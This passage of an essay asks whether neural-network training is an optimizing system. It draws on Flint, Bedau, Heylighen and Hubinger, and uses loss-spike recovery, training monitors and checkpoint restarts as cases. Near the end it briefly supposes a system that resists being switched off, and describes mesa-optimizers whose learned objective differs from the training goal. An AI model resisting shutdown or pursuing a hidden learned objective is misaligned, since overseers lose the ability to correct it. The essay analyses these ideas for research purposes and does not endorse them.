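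Flint's essay itself makes the connection to attractors, and Kosoy is right about the logic. The clause about disturbances is still useful to experimenters, because disturbing a run is the main way to find where its basin of attraction ends.

Kosoy's other objection is that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If a theory of dangerous optimization did not require learning, it would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI. Kosoy also noted that Flint gave no example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent.

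Training is arguably such an example. The same code can fit many datasets that its programmers never saw, so it has some of the adaptability that Kosoy wants from an agent. But in ordinary training on a fixed dataset, it changes only numbers in a computer's memory. It doesn't act on the outside world, either to learn how it works or to bring about a result there.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, so it satisfies Flint's definition. Philosophers had met this difficulty long before, when they tried to define goal-directed behaviour. Bedau calls it the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A marble in a bowl shows both traditional signs of a goal, because it can reach the same state from different starting points and it adjusts when deflected.

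Bedau found a simple counterexample to almost every condition that tries to solve this problem by requiring more complexity. For example, if the system must have two independent restoring forces, one can put a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob. Gravity and magnetism then both pull the bob back, yet the pendulum seems no more goal-directed than before. Bedau proposed instead that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something. The governor that regulates a steam engine qualifies because it benefits the people who use the engine.

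Ordinary training would qualify in the same way, as part of a system that includes the people who want the network. The two accounts differ on an OpenAI run in which a bug reversed the reward. That run was an optimizing system with a new target under Flint's definition, but on Bedau's account it looks more like a malfunction, because the result was of no use to anyone.

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defines a goal as an attractor of a system that is far from equilibrium, meaning one that needs a continuing flow of energy. This condition excludes a ball in a bowl. A computer training a network meets it, but so does a computer simulating the same ball.

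Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that the condition would also exclude Lenia, a simulated world in which some patterns keep their shape as they move, because its rules contain nothing that corresponds to energy. The equations of gradient descent don't either, so whether training meets the condition depends on whether we apply it to the equations or to the computer that runs them. Cool and colleagues suggest a continuous scale based on the structure of a system's attractors, with the ball near one end.

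In their Lenia experiment, they hid parts of the grid from four kinds of moving pattern, and three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions. After a disturbance, a pattern often regained its shape but moved in a new direction, much as a disturbed network can return to its previous loss with different weights. In Lenia, though, a pattern's direction changed greatly only after a long recovery in which the pattern became badly distorted, whereas changing one weight was enough to send the ResNet-20 to a different solution.

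*Defining optimization*, a page by researchers at Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, counts even trivial cases such as attractors as optimizers, but treats agents as the more interesting kind. Flint similarly calls a ball in a valley a weak optimizing system, because it is robust to changes in its position and speed but not, for instance, to being turned into a cube. When a commenter asked about a black hole that swallows the matter around it, Flint agreed that it would count too.

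If we accept this, we learn little about training by calling it an optimizing system. The more important questions are how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand and how large they can be.

### How big is a target?

Flint's definition requires a target set much smaller than the basin, but size depends on how we describe the states. One commenter on the essay pointed out that anyone can enlarge a basin artificially. For example, we could add a 32-bit number that has no effect on training and have the program reset it to zero at every step. The number can start at any of about 4.3 billion values but always ends at zero, so the basin becomes about 4.3 billion times as large while the target stays the same size. Counting the dimensions in which a system is robust has the same weakness.

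The square-root program shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its basin extends to about 22.4 on either side of zero. Computers store small numbers much more densely than large ones, so about half of the 64-bit numbers the program can represent lie inside the basin. If we measure by length on the number line instead, the basin covers only about one part in 10³⁰⁷ of the representable range.

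The commenter suggested choosing the simplest description of the system but acknowledged that people may disagree about which is simplest. For neural networks, it is more practical to measure size by the distribution engineers draw starting weights from.

Another proposal replaces the target set with a ranking of states. Richard Ngo, also commenting on the essay, gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. They have no target speed, because faster is always better. A ranking suits large training runs, which engineers usually stop while the loss is still falling. Flint worried that any system can look like an optimizer under some ranking, and wanted to keep the idea of a system that returns to its course after a disturbance. This worry is less of a problem for training, because engineers specify the loss function before the run starts.

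### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no one can say whether a system is an agent without first deciding where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal.

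Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a particular model fits the system. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The ResNet-20's target is ambiguous in the same way. If its loss always falls below 0.15 within 25,000 steps, the target might be to reach that loss, to reach it by that deadline, or simply to reach a lower loss than it started with.

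Bedau rejects the idea that goals depend on the observer, partly because it would mean that no organism had goals before there were people to take an interest in them. We can study training without settling this, because Flint's definition doesn't require a source of action or a meaningful goal. It needs only two of these choices, a boundary and a target. Once researchers have made them, they can measure whether a disturbed run gets below a loss of 0.15, just as they can measure speed once they have chosen a frame of reference.

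### Where does the system end?

Flint insists on analysing whole physical systems, because a part that something else is optimizing may do nothing by itself. For example, if someone adds noise to a file of weights on a disk, the noise stays there.

To illustrate the wider view, *The ground of optimization* describes a team of builders sealed in a chamber with their materials and a plan for a house. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. The builders and bricks together reliably produce a house, even though the bricks don't repair themselves. Engineers who return a training run to a checkpoint play a similar part to the builders.

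Each time we widen the boundary, the system can correct more disturbances, but it can also fail in new ways:

| What the system includes | What it can correct | What else can now go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Nothing | |
| Weights and training algorithm | Short spikes, moderate noise, some missing parts | Wrong learning rate, damaged code, numerical faults |
| The above and an automatic monitor | Longer spikes, by returning to a checkpoint | Badly chosen limits, a faulty checkpoint |
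| The above and engineers | Repeated failures, bad settings, broken machines | Misjudgments, or nobody watching |

The *K2-Horizon* flagship's monitor, for example, got the run past longer spikes but also kept restarting it from a checkpoint that led to the same failure. Flint's ball and robot have the same trade-off, since a single wrong bit in the robot's code might make it carry the ball uphill.

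Widening the boundary to include the engineers can also change the target. The algorithm lowers the loss, but the engineers want a useful model, and they may change the loss, replace the data or abandon the run to get one. The reversed reward at OpenAI went unnoticed overnight while the researchers slept. The algorithm reached its target, but the larger system, which includes the researchers, failed to produce a useful model.

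Flint thinks that there is often no answer to which part of a larger system is doing the optimizing. A person who is trying to make money needs a working liver, but that doesn't mean the liver is optimizing for money. Rohin Shah offered a more practical approach in a comment. An object solves a task if adding it to a situation turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task, and it does so better if the whole then reaches the target faster or withstands more disturbance. By this test, we can measure a monitor's contribution by training the same model with and without it.

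### Does training have goals?

If a goal is just an attractor of a system with an energy supply, as Heylighen proposes, then low loss could be the goal of a computer training a network. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) sets a stricter condition, that a system has goals when it gathers reliable information about its surroundings and uses that information to keep itself going. A training run gathers information from its data but uses it only to adjust the weights. If the power fails, the update rule does nothing to restore it. The monitor and the engineers keep the run going.

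Training doesn't require predicting what will happen a hundred steps later, either. Each update uses only the current gradient and, with Adam, averages of past ones.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Alex Altair distinguished optimization from agency. He said an agent has to choose between uncertain prospects, such as a likely small gain and a less likely large one, so it needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Gradient descent just follows the slope down. Another commenter replied that gradient descent might still be an agent under a definition that covers anything that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Altair thought this definition strayed too far from the ordinary meaning of "agent".

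Recovery from a loss spike is also no sign of a drive for self-protection. If someone stops the program, the updates stop. Training is very easy to retarget, whereas a system that defended its target would be hard to change. Some other system might resist being switched off, but that would be a separate kind of robustness, and experiments that add noise to weights don't test for it.

We also learn little about the finished network by calling training an optimizing system. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what people or algorithms optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier doesn't generally search for anything when it labels a photograph. Flint likewise says that a face-recognition network is not an optimizing system. After training ends, nothing in the ResNet-20 would correct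 noise in its weights.

A trained network could also be an optimizer itself, for example if it learned to compare possible plans and choose the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and point out that its objective may differ from the one used in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

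They illustrate the problem with an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes. In every training maze the door is red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. The two behave differently only in a new maze with a blue door and some other red object. Even if training reached the highest possible reward from every starting point and after every disturbance, we would still not know which of the two agents it had produced.
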